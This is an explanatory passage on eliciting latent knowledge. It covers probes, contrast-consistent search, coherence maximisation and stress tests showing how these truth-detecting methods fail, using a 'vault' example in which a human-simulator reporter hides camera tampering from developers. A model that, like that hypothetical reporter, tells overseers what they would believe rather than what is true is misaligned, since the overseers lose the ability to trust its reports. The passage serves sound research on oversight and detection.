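This is encouraging evidence for direct translation. A simple reporter, trained only on easy questions with correct labels, could often read the right answer from a model that was giving a wrong one. Gao's worry that the model might not contain the truth did not apply to most of these questions.

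But the experiment can't show whether the probes detected the truth or what Alice would say, because Alice was always right. The researchers had also fine-tuned each model on correct answers to the same kind of question, which may have made correctness unusually easy to detect.

A less ambitious use of the activations is to detect when a model has stopped giving correct answers, without identifying the correct ones. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of the probes on all layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new set of outputs was from the usual pattern. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95, and it needed no examples of Bob's prompts to set up. A method like this could warn developers about the vault even if nobody could build a direct translator.

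### Training without labels for the hard questions

In the easy-to-hard methods mentioned earlier, annotators label only questions they can answer reliably, so the labels contain few shared errors for the model to copy. Peter Hase and colleagues studied this kind of generalisation in 2024. In the experiments with Alice and Bob, probes trained on Alice's easy questions did only slightly worse on her hard ones than probes trained on questions of every difficulty.

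The vault example shows why this may not be enough. Christiano and colleagues started with this method, and both reporters answer all the easy questions correctly. Easy-to-hard generalisation can therefore produce a direct translator only if the network is already biased towards one. For a maths problem, it might be, because checking the steps is simpler than predicting which mistakes a person would overlook.

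Unsupervised elicitation does without labels and usually relies on true answers being consistent with one another. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search, came from Burns and other colleagues in 2022. It takes each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and trains a probe to give each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the loss is

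(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement.

In the vault example, after the thief has hacked the camera, the direct translator answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" by giving "yes" a probability of 0.05 and "no" 0.95, so its loss is 0 + 0.05² = 0.0025. The human simulator gives "yes" 0.95 and "no" 0.05, and its loss is also 0.0025. A probe that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The method rules out that probe but gives the two reporters the same score, because what people believe is usually consistent too.

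The loss would also be the same if the probe swapped true and false throughout. Mallen and colleagues used some correct answers to decide whether a high score from each probe meant true or false, and Canavan and colleagues did the same in their later stress tests. A developer would need at least a few reliable labels for this step.

On the Alice and Bob models, contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it was trained on Alice's easy questions. It recovered only 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on every prompt, even though a method that needs no labels should be able to benefit from the hard questions too. However, its probes rarely switched to following the model's output. If a probe worked well on Alice's easy questions, it usually also worked on Bob's hard ones.

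Internal coherence maximisation, which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a language model to label a whole dataset. It searches for true/false labels that don't contradict one another and are mutually predictable, meaning that the model gives each label a high probability when shown the other examples with their labels. Developers can then fine-tune the same model on these labels.

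Canavan and colleagues report that, for small training sets, models fine-tuned on these labels did as well as models fine-tuned on the correct ones. Ordinary human labels include whatever mistakes the annotators share, so on a task where people often make mistakes, a method that does as well as training on correct labels would do better than training on human ones.

However, researchers can confirm such a match only where they have the correct labels, which is usually on tasks that people can do. In the hacked camera example, the answers people would give are also free of contradictions, and a model trained on a lot of human writing may predict them very easily. Internal coherence maximisation keeps annotators' mistakes out of the training labels, but the model may still introduce the same mistakes from its pretraining.

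### Three stress tests

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. In a typical benchmark, truth is the most prominent difference between the examples, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested the methods on two sizes of Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024. They used a stand-in for coherence maximisation that needs less computation but also has the model label examples repeatedly, using its own earlier labels as a guide.

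#### Features more prominent than truth

In the maths test described earlier, the loss of accuracy depended on which irrelevant feature made one of the two solutions stand out. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points when the prompt included a statement that a professor agreed with one of the answers. Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and putting a solution into the past or future tense usually lowered it by less than 2.

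The professor's opinion is the closest of these to the human simulator, because a probe that tracks it shows developers what a person in the prompt believes rather than which solution is correct. The opinion also had the largest effect, which is a bad sign for any method that relies on truth being the easiest thing to find.

The political statements show that a reporter might learn something other than what is true or what people would say. When the prompt's question was about correctness, every method mainly followed political leaning, except some that combined many probes.

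Even the easy-to-hard probe followed political leaning, although it was trained on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The probe labelled those statements correctly, as both a direct translator and a human simulator would, but it behaved like neither on political statements.

#### Mostly safe examples

The second difficulty is unbalanced data. Anyone looking for malicious computer commands will find mostly harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on command sequences of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe, then tested whether they scored safe sequences higher than malicious ones.

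When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use this training set, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. On the smaller model, contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 when half of the examples were malicious.

Unbalanced data did less harm in mathematics. As the researchers expected, contrast-consistent search did much worse than with balanced data when every solution in the training set was correct, but to their surprise it did as well or better when every solution was wrong. Before training, the method takes the examples that end in "true" and subtracts their average activation from each one, then does the same for those that end in "false". If every solution is wrong, all the examples that end in "true" are false statements, so this step should remove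 most of the information about truth.

These results don't favour either reporter, since a competent person could also recognise many of the malicious commands. They show that an unsupervised method may find neither truth nor human opinion if its examples hardly differ in either.

#### Questions without an answer

For the third test, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give clear scores to the maths solutions and intermediate scores to the political claims. If Vₘ and Vₚ are the variances of the scores for maths and politics, and d is the difference between their averages, the measure of success was

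½Vₘ / (½Vₘ + ½Vₚ + ¼d²).

With equal averages and variances of 4 for maths and 1 for politics, this is 2 / 2.5, or 80%. If the two variances are equal, it is 50%. Every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method scored below 60%, including some that separated right from wrong maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. The methods were about as confident about political claims as about arithmetic.

If a claim is neither true nor false, a direct translator should have no firm yes or no to report, but a human simulator might well have one, because the people it simulates hold firm opinions. But overconfidence about such claims doesn't by itself prove that a method found those opinions. Contrast-consistent search, for example, partly separated the examples by whether they came from the maths set or the political set.

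Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods or methods that fine-tune the whole model. They also acknowledge that a mixture of arithmetic and politics is artificial. Combining many probes helped in some tests but wasn't reliable either.

In real use, developers would have no correct answers to check against, so they might not notice such a failure until it caused serious harm. As a precaution for the vault, Christiano and colleagues suggest training several reporters in different ways and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. If all the reporters answer the easy questions correctly but disagree about a hard one, the ones giving the reassuring answer are more likely to be simulating a person. The precaution works only if at least one reporter detects the theft, and it stops working if developers reward reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.
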